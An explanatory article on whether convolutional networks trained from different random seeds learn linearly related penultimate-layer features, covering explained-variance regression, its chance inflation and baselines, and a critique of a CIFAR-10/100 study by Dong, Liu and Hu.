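# Do networks trained from different random seeds learn linearly related features? Explained variance between pairs of convolutional networks

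## Two networks, one task, different random seeds

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes an image and guesses what it shows. It contains thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure adjusts them until the network's guesses are right on a large set of labelled examples. The weights usually start at random values. Two training runs that differ only in these starting values often produce networks with almost the same accuracy but quite different weights. Have the two networks still learned the same features, meaning the same intermediate measurements of an image? In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) named this possible agreement "convergent learning", the tendency of separately trained networks to learn the same features, either individually or as groups that span the same space.

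### From pixels to class scores

Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those in the layer before. A colour image 32 pixels on a side is a 32×32×3 block of numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), used for teaching at Stanford, gives the example of a 5×5×3 filter. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies the 75 pairs of numbers, sums the products and adds a constant to get a single number that measures how well the patch matches the filter. Sliding the filter over every position gives a 28×28 map, and six filters give six maps.

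A non-linear step follows, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A pooling step often comes next, which shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces the design to two kinds of cell that Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats. Filters resemble the first kind, which responds to a bar of a given orientation at a given place, and pooling resembles the second, which tolerates small shifts in the bar's position.

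A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs, and a unit is whatever produces one of them. In a fully connected layer, each unit takes input from the entire previous layer and outputs one number per image. The term is a little ambiguous in convolutional layers, where one filter produces a whole map of activations. Li, Yosinski and colleagues use "unit", "neuron", "channel" and "filter" interchangeably.

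Most of these networks end in the same way. The smallest one that Dong, Liu and Hu (2020), in *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex*, trained has three rounds of convolution and pooling, then a fully connected layer of 64 units, then 10 outputs, one per class. The 64-unit layer is the penultimate layer. The outputs are weighted sums of its activations: if *h* is the list of 64 activations, the ten class scores are *z = Wh + b*, with *W* a 10×64 matrix of weights and *b* ten constants. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities,

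*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*,

and the class with the largest probability becomes the label. So the last step is a plain linear classifier. Any hard work of telling cats from dogs has to happen earlier, which is why the penultimate layer gets so much attention.

A random seed is the integer that starts a computer's random number generator, and here "different seeds" means different starting weights. In the strictest experiments, nothing else differs between the two runs. In other experiments, including those in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025), the seed also shuffles the order of the training images.

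Dong, Liu and Hu measure explained variance using two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32×32 pixels, in ten classes (airplane, cat, frog and truck, for example). CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but divides them into 100 classes, some of them similar, such as otter, beaver and seal. It therefore has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Other work on seeds uses ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand categories. The CIFAR networks are small by current standards and a little old-fashioned, since transformers have replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision, but training one twice takes little compute.

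### Why unit 1 is not unit 1

To compare two networks, feed both the same *n* images and write down the activations of the *p* units in one layer. This gives a matrix with one row per image and one column per unit, and "representation" means that matrix, as it does in the survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. For the 64-unit layer and the CIFAR-10 test set it is 10,000 by 64. An invented layer with two units and three images will do for illustration:

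| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 1 |
| ship | 0 | 3 |

Comparing unit 1 of one network with unit 1 of the other is meaningless, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. A hidden layer influences the next one only through a sum over its units, *Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)*, where *wⱼ* and *bⱼ* are the incoming weights and constant of unit *j*, *σ* is the non-linear step and *aⱼ* holds the outgoing weights. Since the order of terms doesn't affect a sum, swapping two units along with their constants and all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes this symmetry. A layer of *d* units has *d*! possible orderings, or about 10⁸⁹ for 64 units. Random initialization treats all units in a layer alike, so nothing steers a wheel detector toward the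 same position in both runs.

Comparing weights also fails because a ReLU unit's weights can be rescaled without changing what the network computes. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change, so two matched units can do the same job with different weights. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, prefer activations for a more general reason: a unit's responses to real images describe the function it computes on the kind of input that matters.

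### Three senses of "the same features"

*X* is the first network's matrix and *Y* is the second's. If a comparison of the two should ignore the order of the columns, there are three common choices for what else to ignore, each allowing more differences than the last.

- Equal up to reordering: *Y = XP*, where *P* only shuffles columns. Every unit has an exact twin somewhere in the other network.
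- Equal up to rotation: *Y = XQ*, where *Q* turns the whole cloud of images rigidly about the origin (mathematicians call such a matrix orthogonal, and it may also reflect). Single units need not match, but all distances and angles between images do.
- Equal up to an invertible linear map: *Y = XA*, where *A* is any matrix that another matrix can undo. The map may stretch, squeeze and shear the cloud.

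Applied to the toy layer, the three look like this:

| Image | Original *X* | Reordered *XP* | Rotated *XQ* | Linearly mapped *XA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | (4, 2) |
| dog | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (3, 1) |
| ship | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (−2.4, 1.8) | (3, 0) |

The rotation is about 53 degrees. In the last column, the new unit 1 is twice the old unit 1 plus the old unit 2, and the new unit 2 is the old unit 1. This change loses no information, because the old unit 2 equals the new unit 1 minus twice the new unit 2 for all three images.

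Each sense has a standard fitting procedure. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) applies all three procedures to penultimate layers. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing of units, the Procrustes method finds the best rotation plus one overall scale factor, and ordinary least squares finds the best linear map.

The argument for the linear sense is that the following layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can undo *A* by adjusting its own weights. For example, a unit in that layer that weights the original activations by 3 and 1 gets 6 for the cat, 4 for the dog and 3 for the ship. If it receives the last column of the table instead, it gets the same values with weights of 1 and 1. In general, replacing *X* by *XA* and the next weights *W* by *A⁻¹W* leaves the product *XW* unchanged, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) write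 in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that if two groups of units span the same space, the next layer can get the same information from either. Dong, Liu and Hu also adopt the linear sense, following the convention in computational neuroscience, and treat two representations as the same if a linear transformation relates them and different otherwise.

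The next layer can undo any invertible *A*, but the layer itself cannot always produce *XA*. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so no ReLU layer can produce the rotated column of the table, which contains −2.4. Zhao and colleagues show that every invertible matrix is a symmetry of a purely linear hidden layer, whereas the symmetries of a ReLU layer are reordering and positive rescaling of single units. Two training runs will therefore differ by an arbitrary reordering. The architecture gives no comparable reason to expect that they differ only by a general linear map, so experiments have to test whether they do.

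The linear sense also discards information about which unit carries what, so a feature that sits in one unit of the first network may be spread across forty units of the second. It discards scale too. In the original toy layer the dog is closer to the cat (1.4) than to the ship (2.2), but after the linear map it is closer to the ship (1.0) than to the cat (1.4). Kornblith and colleagues think this loss of information is serious enough to prefer rotations, with one overall scale factor allowed. They argue that stretching some directions and squeezing others changes what a network learns and when, because gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights, makes its fastest progress along the directions in which its inputs vary most. A fixed rotation does not have this effect, provided that the random starting weights favour no direction.

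Which side is right depends on how the features are used. *A* doesn't change what a later linear step could extract in principle. But fitting that step to limited data usually involves a penalty on large weights. Scale then matters in practice, because extracting a signal from a low-variance direction requires large weights.

### Who wants to know

The question has a practical edge in neuroscience. The inferotemporal cortex, or IT, is the region of the primate brain that most researchers regard as the last stage of visual object recognition. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, found that a network optimised for recognising objects, and never fitted to brain data, could predict how IT neurons respond. The method is regression: show the same images to an animal and a network, fit each neuron's activity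 as a weighted sum of the units' activations, and test the fit on images left out of the fitting. Yamins and DiCarlo (2016), in *Using goal-driven deep learning models to understand sensory cortex*, built this into a general programme, the goal-driven approach, in which one trains a network on the task alone and then takes its layers as models of brain areas. Dong, Liu and Hu describe the penultimate layer as the model of IT. (Lindsay calls it the last layer, probably because the classifier on top does not always count as one.)

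Dong and colleagues object that the programme presumes an answer to the unsettled question of whether optimising for the task leads to one pattern of penultimate activations or many. A linear relationship is the right one to test for here. If *Y = XA*, an ordinary regression on *Y* gives the same predictions for every neuron as a regression on *X*, so it does not matter which network the neuroscientist trained. If no such *A* exists, the model of the brain depends on the seed, and that dependence goes unacknowledged.

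One reply is that brains also differ between individuals. Thobani and colleagues point out that the number of neurons in the human neocortex can vary by up to a factor of two between people, so a good model should resemble one member of a varied population. They treat networks from different seeds as simulated animals and look for the strictest kind of map that still links one animal to another. I think this approach is compatible with the objection, because it accepts that the networks differ and asks what kind of map connects them.

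Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what goes on inside trained networks, care about this question for a different reason: they need to know whether an explanation of one network carries over to another. Suppose unit 17 of a network responds to wheels. If a network retrained from another seed has the same units in a different order, it also has a wheel unit, under another number. If the two networks are only linearly related, the wheel signal is a weighted sum of the second network's units, and an explanation in terms of single units does not carry over. If they are not even linearly related, the explanation may apply only to one training run. Perfect agreement is not quite what everyone wants, though. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which compares language models across seeds, acknowledges "some tension in desiring universality" while also aiming to detect real differences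 between seeds.

### The question, and a different one

Dong, Liu and Hu call two networks a similar performing pair if they have the same architecture, the same training data and similar accuracy, but different weights. Their definition does not say where the difference comes from; here, the networks start from different weights. Given the same images, the two networks produce the penultimate matrices *X* and *Y*. The explained variance is the share of the total variance in *Y* that the best linear map from *X* can predict. It replaces a yes-or-no definition that two real networks would almost never satisfy exactly.

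Two networks with equal accuracy may still give different labels. If each is right on 90% of the test images, they may disagree on none of them or on as many as a fifth, depending on whether they fail on the same ones. Agreement on labels does not show that the networks have learned similar features either. Klabunde and colleagues note that two networks with matching outputs may have reached them through dissimilar representations. If the outputs clearly differ, however, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classifier accounts for the whole difference.

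## How explained variance between two networks is computed

Explained variance is computed with an ordinary linear regression that predicts one network's activation matrix, *X*, from another's, *Y*, with both recorded on the same *n* images. The notation follows Kornblith and colleagues.

### The regression

Start by centring: from each column, subtract that unit's mean activation over the images. This removes the unit's baseline level, which carries no information about differences between images, and it makes a separate constant in the linear map unnecessary. Then look for a matrix *B* such that *YB* comes as close as possible to *X*. *B* has one row per unit of *Y* and one column per unit of *X*. Each column is a recipe for one unit of *X*: so much of the first unit of *Y*, so much of the second, and so on. Least squares picks the *B* with the smallest sum of squared errors over all images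 and units. The explained variance is

*R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²*,

where the minimum runs over all possible matrices *B*, and the double bars with the square mean "square every entry and add them up". Because the columns are centred, ‖*X*‖² is proportional to the total variance of the target's units. The fraction is therefore the share of variance that the regression misses. *R²* is 1 if every unit of *X* is an exact weighted sum of units of *Y*, and 0 if *Y* is no help at all.

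The same number has a second form,

*R² = ‖QᵀX‖² / ‖X‖²*,

which is easier to reason with. Think of each column as an arrow in a space with *n* axes, one per image. The weighted sums of *Y*'s columns fill a flat subspace of that space. *Q* is a matrix whose columns are arrows of length one, all perpendicular to each other, that span the same subspace (an orthonormal basis), and *Qᵀ* is *Q* with its rows and columns exchanged. The best prediction of *X* is its shadow on the subspace, *QQᵀX*. The error is perpendicular to the shadow, so Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖*X*‖² = ‖*QᵀX*‖² + ‖*X − YB*‖² for the best *B*, and dividing by ‖*X*‖² turns one form into the other.

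The toy layer with the cat, the dog and the ship is small enough to do by hand. Let its unit 1, with activations 2, 1 and 0, be the whole of *Y*, and its unit 2, with 0, 1 and 3, the whole of *X*. After centring they are (1, 0, −1) and (−1.33, −0.33, 1.67). The best *B* is the single number −1.5, which predicts (−1.5, 0, 1.5). The squared errors add up to 0.17, the squares of the target to 4.67, and the explained variance is 96%. (With three images this means next to nothing, for reasons that come below.)

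An invertible linear map applied to the predictor *Y* does not change its subspace, so *R²* stays the same, but a linear map applied to the target *X* can change *R²*. Kornblith and colleagues therefore list regression as invariant to such maps only on the predictor's side. This is slightly awkward for a measure that stands in for "the same up to a linear map". An *R²* of 100% fits that definition well, but a lower value also depends on how large the target's activations are.

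### Averaging over units

Suppose *X* has two uncorrelated units with variances 9 and 1, and *Y* predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all. The formula pools the variance of all units, so it gives 9/10, or 90%. Computing *R²* for each unit and taking the mean gives (100% + 0%)/2, or 50%. Both are valid averages of the per-unit *R²* values, but the pooled figure weights each unit by its variance.

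Both averages can move when nothing of substance has changed:

| Target *X* | Pooled | Mean over units |
|---|---|---|
| Variances 9 and 1, first unit predictable | 90% | 50% |
| The same, first unit divided by 3 | 50% | 50% |
| The original, rotated by 45 degrees | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, both units have a variance of 1. Rescaling a ReLU unit in this way can leave the network's outputs unchanged, but it lowers the pooled figure by 40 points. In the third row, each new unit is an equal mixture of the old two and has a variance of 5, of which 4.5 is predictable. The pooled figure therefore depends on the scale of the units, and the mean over units depends on how the network divides its features among them.

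Pooling gives the most weight to the directions in which *X* varies most. Directions in *Y* are not weighted this way, because least squares can multiply a faint signal in *Y* by a large number. A feature that accounts for most of the variance in *X* but very little in *Y* may therefore still count as fully explained.

### Direction

Explained variance can depend on which network is used to predict the other. Suppose network A has two units, one carrying feature *a* and the other feature *b*, and the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network B also has two units, but both carry *a*. A linear map from A to B explains all of B's variance. A linear map from B to A explains only half of A's variance, because it predicts *a* perfectly and *b* not at all. The first figure alone would wrongly suggest that the two networks are linearly equivalent.

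Definitions of exact equivalence have to exclude this case. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) defines two networks as weakly equivalent at a layer if a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activity exactly into the other's, and never converts two different activity patterns into the same one. The map from A to B fails the second condition because it discards *b*. In real networks, explained variance doesn't reach 100% in either direction, so the practical equivalent is to report both directions. Two seeds of one architecture have no natural order, so the two directions should have the same average over many pairs, but they can differ within a single pair.

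### Which images, and what kind of fit

The formula above scores the map on the same images that determined it. The alternative is to fit *B* on some images, freeze it, and score it on others. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) defines the held-out version as

*R² = 1 − MSE(map) / MSE(mean)*,

where MSE is the mean squared error on the held-out images and "mean" stands for a rival that ignores the network and always predicts the average of the fitting images. This version can go below zero, when the map does worse than that rival.

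Images held out when fitting the map may still have been used to train the networks. A network usually labels its own training images better than new ones, so agreement on those images may not carry over. Testing on images used for neither purpose is safer. In *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020) did this by fitting maps between ImageNet networks on the 1.3 million training images and testing them on validation images.

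Ordinary least squares does badly on new images when the predictor has many units. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, *α‖B‖²*, to the squared error, which worsens the fit to the training images but often improves the fit to new ones. Partial least squares compresses the predictor into a few weighted sums, chosen to vary with the target, then regresses the target on them. *A Data-Driven Analysis of the Perceptual and Neural Responses to Natural Objects* compared partial least squares with ordinary regression for predicting brain responses from 66 image features, fitting on 480 kinds of object and testing on 240 others. Partial least squares reduced the 66 predictors to five and lost only a little explained variance in visual areas. In other areas, where responses were noisier, it did better than ordinary regression, which had overfitted.

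A penalty also brings back the scale of *Y*, which plain least squares ignores. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out how much this matters. Their theory splits the unexplained share of variance after *m* fitting images into a sum over the predictor's principal directions,

*1 − R² = Σᵢ Wᵢ Eᵢ(m)*.

*Wᵢ* is the share of the target's variance that lies along direction *i*, and *Eᵢ(m)* is the fraction of that share still unpredicted after fitting on *m* images. *Eᵢ* shrinks fastest for the directions in which the predictor varies most. Two networks that span the same space can therefore have different held-out scores if the relevant signal has low variance in one. The equation closely matched the measured errors when Canatar and colleagues predicted neural responses from 516 layers of 32 networks.

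Discussing a penalised method related to regression, Kornblith and colleagues grant that a well-chosen penalty improves prediction on new data but object that it makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. Their objection seems right and is a reason to report the penalty with the result, but it isn't much of a reason to avoid held-out scoring, which needs no penalty as long as images far outnumber units.

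For convolutional layers, we also have to decide how to handle spatial position. A layer with 256 filters and 4×4 maps produces 4,096 numbers per image, and there are three ways to turn them into columns.

- Averaging each map over its positions leaves 256 columns and discards where in the image a feature occurred. The small CIFAR-10 network of Kornblith and colleagues ends in such a layer, with 64 units.
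- Flattening keeps all 4,096 numbers as separate columns, as Canatar and colleagues do. The linear map may then predict a feature at the top left from one at the bottom right.
- A 1×1 convolution treats every position of every image as a row of its own and applies one 256×256 matrix to all of them, so that features have to match at the same place. This gives sixteen times as many rows, but neighbouring positions resemble each other and are not worth sixteen times as many images.

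Feature maps of different sizes also need interpolation, which McNeely-White and colleagues say significantly affects how well such a mapping performs. They avoided it by comparing only the layer just before the classifier.

### What neuroscientists chose

Yamins and colleagues applied their regression separately to each of 168 recording sites in IT. They squared the correlation between predicted and actual responses on the held-out images, normalised it by the site's variability from trial to trial, and took the median over sites. Their best network explained 48.5% of the explainable variance. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), Cadieu, Hong and colleagues fitted a ridge regression on 80% of the images and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this for ten random splits. The public benchmark Brain-Score uses partial least squares with 25 components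 and ten-fold cross-validation, according to *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023). Canatar and colleagues found that ridge regression and partial least squares ranked networks very similarly, so the choice between them may not matter much for rankings.

The field has thus mostly settled on scoring each neuron separately, on held-out images, and predicting only from network to brain. Two of its conventions don't transfer well to pairs of networks. The first is using squared correlation, which ignores errors of scale. A prediction that is always twice too large still scores 100%, whereas *R²* counts the excess as error. The second is correcting for noise. A neuron responds differently each time it sees the same picture, and *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the resulting noise ceiling, a limit on the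 variance that any deterministic model can predict. A trained classifier normally gives the same activations every time, so there is no noise to correct for. A score of 48.5% of the *explainable* variance in IT is therefore not comparable to 48.5% of all the variance in a network.

Dong and colleagues call explained variance the "traditionally used measure" but give no formula. They do not specify the direction, how they split the data between fitting and scoring, or what they average over to get their "mean EV". Their values, which range from about 54% to 88%, could have been computed with several of the variants above.

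### High scores from unrelated activations

Even if the activations in *Y* are unrelated to those in *X*, the regression has an expected in-sample score of *p*/(*n* − 1). The entries of each centred column sum to zero, so the columns lie in a space of *n* − 1 dimensions. The *p* units of *Y* span a *p*-dimensional subspace of this space, and a randomly oriented subspace of that size captures, on average, a share *p*/(*n* − 1) of any vector's squared length.

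| Predictor columns *p* | Images *n* | Expected *R²* by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 256 | 10,000 | 2.6% |
| 256 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 4,096 (256 filters, 4×4 positions, flattened) | 10,000 | 41% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 100% |

For a fully connected layer of 64 units and the CIFAR-10 test set, chance is negligible. Flattening a modest convolutional layer makes it enormous.

The inflation is smaller when the networks really are related, because overfitting can only add to the score from variance that the real relationship leaves unexplained. If the best map would explain a share *ρ²* given unlimited images, the in-sample score is roughly *ρ²* + (1 − *ρ²*)·*p*/(*n* − 1). With *ρ²* = 60%, *p* = 256 units and *n* = 1,000 images, that is about 70%. Held-out scores are too low instead. For normally distributed activations, plain least squares fitted on the same 1,000 images would score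 about 46% on new ones. Both figures approach 60% as the number of images grows.

Dong and colleagues measured explained variance on subsets of 1,000 to 10,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set and found that it stabilized at around 3,000 images. This is some evidence that their results are not grossly inflated, because a regression on 4,096 columns, fitted and scored on the same images, would normally explain 100% of the variance for every subset of up to 4,000 images.

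In the last row of the table, the score no longer depends on the networks. The toy layer shows why. Centred responses to three images have only two available dimensions, and the layer's two independent units span both. A linear combination of these units plus a constant can therefore reproduce any third unit exactly. For example, a unit that responds to the cat with 5, to the dog with 0 and to the ship with 1 equals 11 times unit 1 plus 6 times unit 2, minus 17.

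Kornblith and colleagues prove the general version as their Theorem 1, which covers any similarity score *s*(*Y*, *X*) that stays the same when an invertible linear map acts on *Y*. If two predictor matrices *Y₁* and *Y₂* each have *n* rows, *p* columns and rank *n*, then *s*(*Y₁*, *X*) = *s*(*Y₂*, *X*), however else the matrices differ. Rank *n* means that the *n* rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many units as images.

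The proof constructs an invertible linear map from *Y₁* to *Y₂*. Adding *p* − *n* further independent rows to each matrix gives square, invertible matrices *Y₁′* and *Y₂′*. The matrix *A* = (*Y₁′*)⁻¹*Y₂′* is then invertible, and *Y₁′A* = *Y₂′*. The top *n* rows of this equation are *Y₁A* = *Y₂*. Since multiplying a predictor by an invertible matrix does not change *s*, the two predictors get the same score, even if one is a trained network and the other a table of random numbers. For in-sample explained variance, that score is 100%. Centring lowers the maximum rank to *n* − 1, and the same argument then holds with *n* − 1 dimensions in place of *n*.

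A convolutional layer can easily have more units than there are images to fit. A layer with 64 filters that keeps all 32×32 positions has 65,536 units, while the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. Kornblith and colleagues find it somewhat unnatural that a similarity measure could need more images than the network was trained on. Scoring on held-out images avoids the tied scores, but plain least squares then has no unique answer, because infinitely many matrices *B* fit the original images perfectly and give different predictions for new ones. A further rule, such as a ridge penalty, is needed to select one.

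### Baselines

Held-out scoring prevents the score from rising merely because a network has more units. Shuffling the images checks that this has worked. The rows of *Y* are permuted, so that the first network's response to one image is paired with the second network's response to another, and the whole procedure is repeated. This removes the correspondence between responses but preserves the widths, variances and number of images, so any remaining score is an artefact. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) uses this test to check for shared dimensions of activity between people.

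Comparing against untrained networks, which have the same architecture but random weights, tests whether the agreement depends on learning, which a shuffle cannot do. An untrained network's filters still respond to patches of the same pictures, so its outputs are not just random numbers. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks often predict neural responses substantially better than chance, though typically less well than trained ones. Canatar and colleagues found that training improved predictions clearly in IT but only slightly in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

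Untrained networks can serve as a baseline in two ways. Predicting one untrained network from another measures how much agreement the architecture and images produce without training. Predicting a trained network from an untrained one measures how much of the learned representation was available before learning. The two results can differ widely. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained networks shared dimensions with each other far above chance, but that these dimensions differed strongly from the learned ones. It also used random noise and the main components of the raw pixels as baselines, which are both easy to add.

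The class labels provide another baseline. Two accurate classifiers both separate cats from trucks, and some of their explained variance must come from that. Yamins and colleagues ran the equivalent test on IT, using hypothetical models with perfect access to the category labels. These models predicted the neurons above chance but significantly less well than the network did. For two CIFAR-10 networks, one would compute this baseline by regressing *X* on ten columns that mark the class of each image. Any explained variance above the baseline must come from similarities in how the networks represent differences within a class, or in how their errors and uncertainty are distributed.

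Kornblith and colleagues tested whether similarity scores can identify corresponding layers. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. They found the corresponding layer 45% of the time using linear regression, with the scores for the two directions added together, and 99% of the time using centred kernel alignment, which compares how the networks relate images to each other. High explained variance between two penultimate layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers specifically match, unless the neighbouring layers score clearly lower.

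## Explained variance measured on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

In May 2019, Kornblith and colleagues wrote that they knew of no work using linear regression to measure how similar two networks' representations are. A month later, Dong, Liu and Hu used linear regression to compare pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (*Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, 2019). Their 2020 journal article reports the same figures.

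### Six designs, two seeds each

The six designs, D1 to D6, are plain stacks of convolutional layers with a linear classifier on top.

| Design | Layers | Filters per layer, block by block | Weights (millions) | Trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 5 | 32, 32, 64, then 64 fully connected units | 0.14 | CIFAR-10 |
| D2 | 8 | 32 ×2, 64 ×2, 128 ×2, 256 | 0.6 | CIFAR-10 |
| D3 | 8 | 64 ×2, 128 ×2, 256 ×2, 512 | 2.3 | both |
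| D4 | 8 | 128 ×2, 256 ×2, 512 ×2, 1,024 | 9.3 | CIFAR-100 |
| D5 | 15 | 32 ×4, 64 ×4, 128 ×4, 256 ×2 | 1.6 | CIFAR-10 |
| D6 | 9 | 64, 128, 256 ×2, 512 ×2, 512 ×2 | 9.2 | both |

"64 ×2" means two successive layers of 64 filters each. Max-pooling follows every convolutional block. The layer count includes the classifier. The weight counts are approximate, calculated by multiplying the layer sizes.

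Unlike the other five designs, D1 has 5×5 filters instead of 3×3, no batch normalisation (which rescales each filter's output to a standard mean and spread during training), and a fully connected hidden layer. In the other five, the classifier takes the pooled output of the last convolutional block directly as its input, so this pooled output is the penultimate layer.

Dong and colleagues randomly chose 5,000 of the 6,000 images in each CIFAR-10 class for training, and 500 of the 600 in each CIFAR-100 class, and kept the rest for testing. Both test sets have 10,000 images, the same size as the official ones, but the split is different. The researchers then trained each design from two random initialisations and compared the penultimate layers. Their charts show two networks per design, labelled Net1 and Net2, so each result seems to rest on a single pair, and "mean" explained variance is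 probably a mean over units. With one pair per design, we can't tell how much the figure would change with a third seed.

### The main result

Mean explained variance ranged from 63.4% to 87.5% across the five designs on CIFAR-10, and from 53.6% to 65.9% across the three on CIFAR-100. The values for individual designs appear only as bars in a chart.

The prediction errors are larger than these percentages may suggest. The typical error in predicting a unit is √(1 − *R²*) times that unit's standard deviation. At 87.5% explained variance, the error is about 35% of a standard deviation. At 63.4% it is 60%, and at 53.6% it is 68%. Always predicting the unit's average would give an error of 100%.

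Pairs appear to agree less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the two ranges cover partly different networks, since only D3 and D6 ran on both datasets. Based on these ranges, D3 and D6 each scored at most 65.9% on CIFAR-100 and at least 63.4% on CIFAR-10, so neither can have scored more than 2.5 points higher on CIFAR-100.

Dong and colleagues deliberately trained the second network in one D1 pair towards a non-linear relation with the first, yet explained variance on CIFAR-10 was 51.2%. Half the variance can therefore remain linearly predictable in a pair built to differ, so 63.4%, the lower end of the ordinary range, is less impressive than its distance from zero suggests.

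### Correct images, noisy images and fewer images

Dong and colleagues recomputed explained variance on correctly classified images alone to test whether misclassified images caused most of the disagreement between networks. In most cases the change was negligible. They suggest that errors are too small a share of the test set to matter. That explanation is weaker for CIFAR-100, where networks of this size usually get a quarter or more of the images wrong. On CIFAR-10, an eighth to a third of the variance remains unexplained even on images that the networks label correctly, so the mismatch is not limited to errors.

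The next test added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. The noise had a standard deviation *σ* of 0.01 to 0.1, in seven steps, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The largest *σ* is about 25 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy fell notably, but explained variance hardly changed, even at *σ* = 0.1.

A label depends only on which class score is largest, so a small shift in activations can change it. If the same noisy image shifts both networks' activations in related ways, one network's activations can still predict the other's even when the label changes. The result would mean more if the linear map were fitted on clean images and still worked on noisy ones, but Dong and colleagues do not say whether they refitted it at each noise level. They present the test as relevant to adversarial images, which contain tiny changes that fool a classifier. Random noise is a much milder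 challenge, because an attacker computes adversarial changes to do the most damage to a particular network.

Agreement between seeds can be lower when the images are changed more strongly. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared ImageNet networks across seeds on 17 altered sets of images, including silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures with inverted colours. In the late layers, agreement between seeds was lower on the sets where accuracy was lower. So the noise result probably holds only for mild corruption.

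Dong and colleagues tested smaller image sets because experiments on animals can rarely show more than a few thousand images. Explained variance stabilized once the sets reached around 3,000 images, whether they drew the images from the whole CIFAR-10 test set or only from the correctly classified part.

### The most selective units

Some units respond to almost every image and others to very few. Dong and colleagues measured this selectivity by kurtosis, the average fourth power of a unit's activation after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If a unit responds equally strongly to some images and not at all to the rest, its kurtosis is 1 when it responds to half of the images and about 98 when it responds to one in a hundred.

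They ranked the units of each network by kurtosis and computed explained variance between the top 10% of each, then the top 20%, and so on up to all units. Explained variance rose steadily as they included more units. They conclude that selectivity influences explained variance and that more selective units agree less across seeds. They relate this to *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, in which Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that a unit's selectivity does not indicate its importance for performance on new images.

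The design cannot support the conclusion about selectivity, because using fewer units also means using fewer predictors. Suppose two networks each have 500 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and the second network is a random rotation of the first. All 500 units of one network explain 100% of the variance in the other. But 50 units span only a tenth of the available directions, so on average they explain 10% of the variance in 50 units of the other network. With 250 units from each, the figure is 50%. Explained variance therefore rises with the number of units, regardless of their selectivity. Real units are correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

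Dong and colleagues don't report two simple controls that would distinguish between the explanations. One is to repeat the test with randomly chosen units in the same numbers. The other is to keep all units of one network as predictors and check whether the selective units of the other network are harder to predict.

The curve is evidence against the two networks being identical up to reordering. If they were, the most selective tenth of one would exactly match the most selective tenth of the other, and explained variance would be 100% at every percentage.

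### How much could be chance?

Dong and colleagues don't say in either version of the work whether they scored the linear map on held-out images, so part of each explained-variance figure could be due to chance.

The size of that part depends on the number of columns in the predictor, and so on pooling. With the usual 2×2 pooling, a 32-pixel image shrinks to a 2×2 map after four rounds, as in D2 to D5, and to a single position after five, as in D6. Keeping all positions gives the following in-sample scores for unrelated activations:

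| Design | Columns | Chance, 10,000 images | Chance, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 64 | 0.6% | 6% |
| D2, D5 | 1,024 | 10% | 100% |
| D3 | 2,048 | 20% | 100% |
| D4 | 4,096 | 41% | 100% |
| D6 | 512 | 5% | 51% |

Averaging over the four positions would divide the columns for D2 to D5 by four, and D4's chance level on the full test set would drop to 10%.

With 10,000 images, whether the scores are in-sample makes little difference for D1 and D6, but it could change the result for D4 a lot. D4's score on CIFAR-100 is between 53.6% and 65.9%. If that score is in-sample and the regression used 4,096 columns, a linear map could actually explain only about 21% to 42% of the variance.

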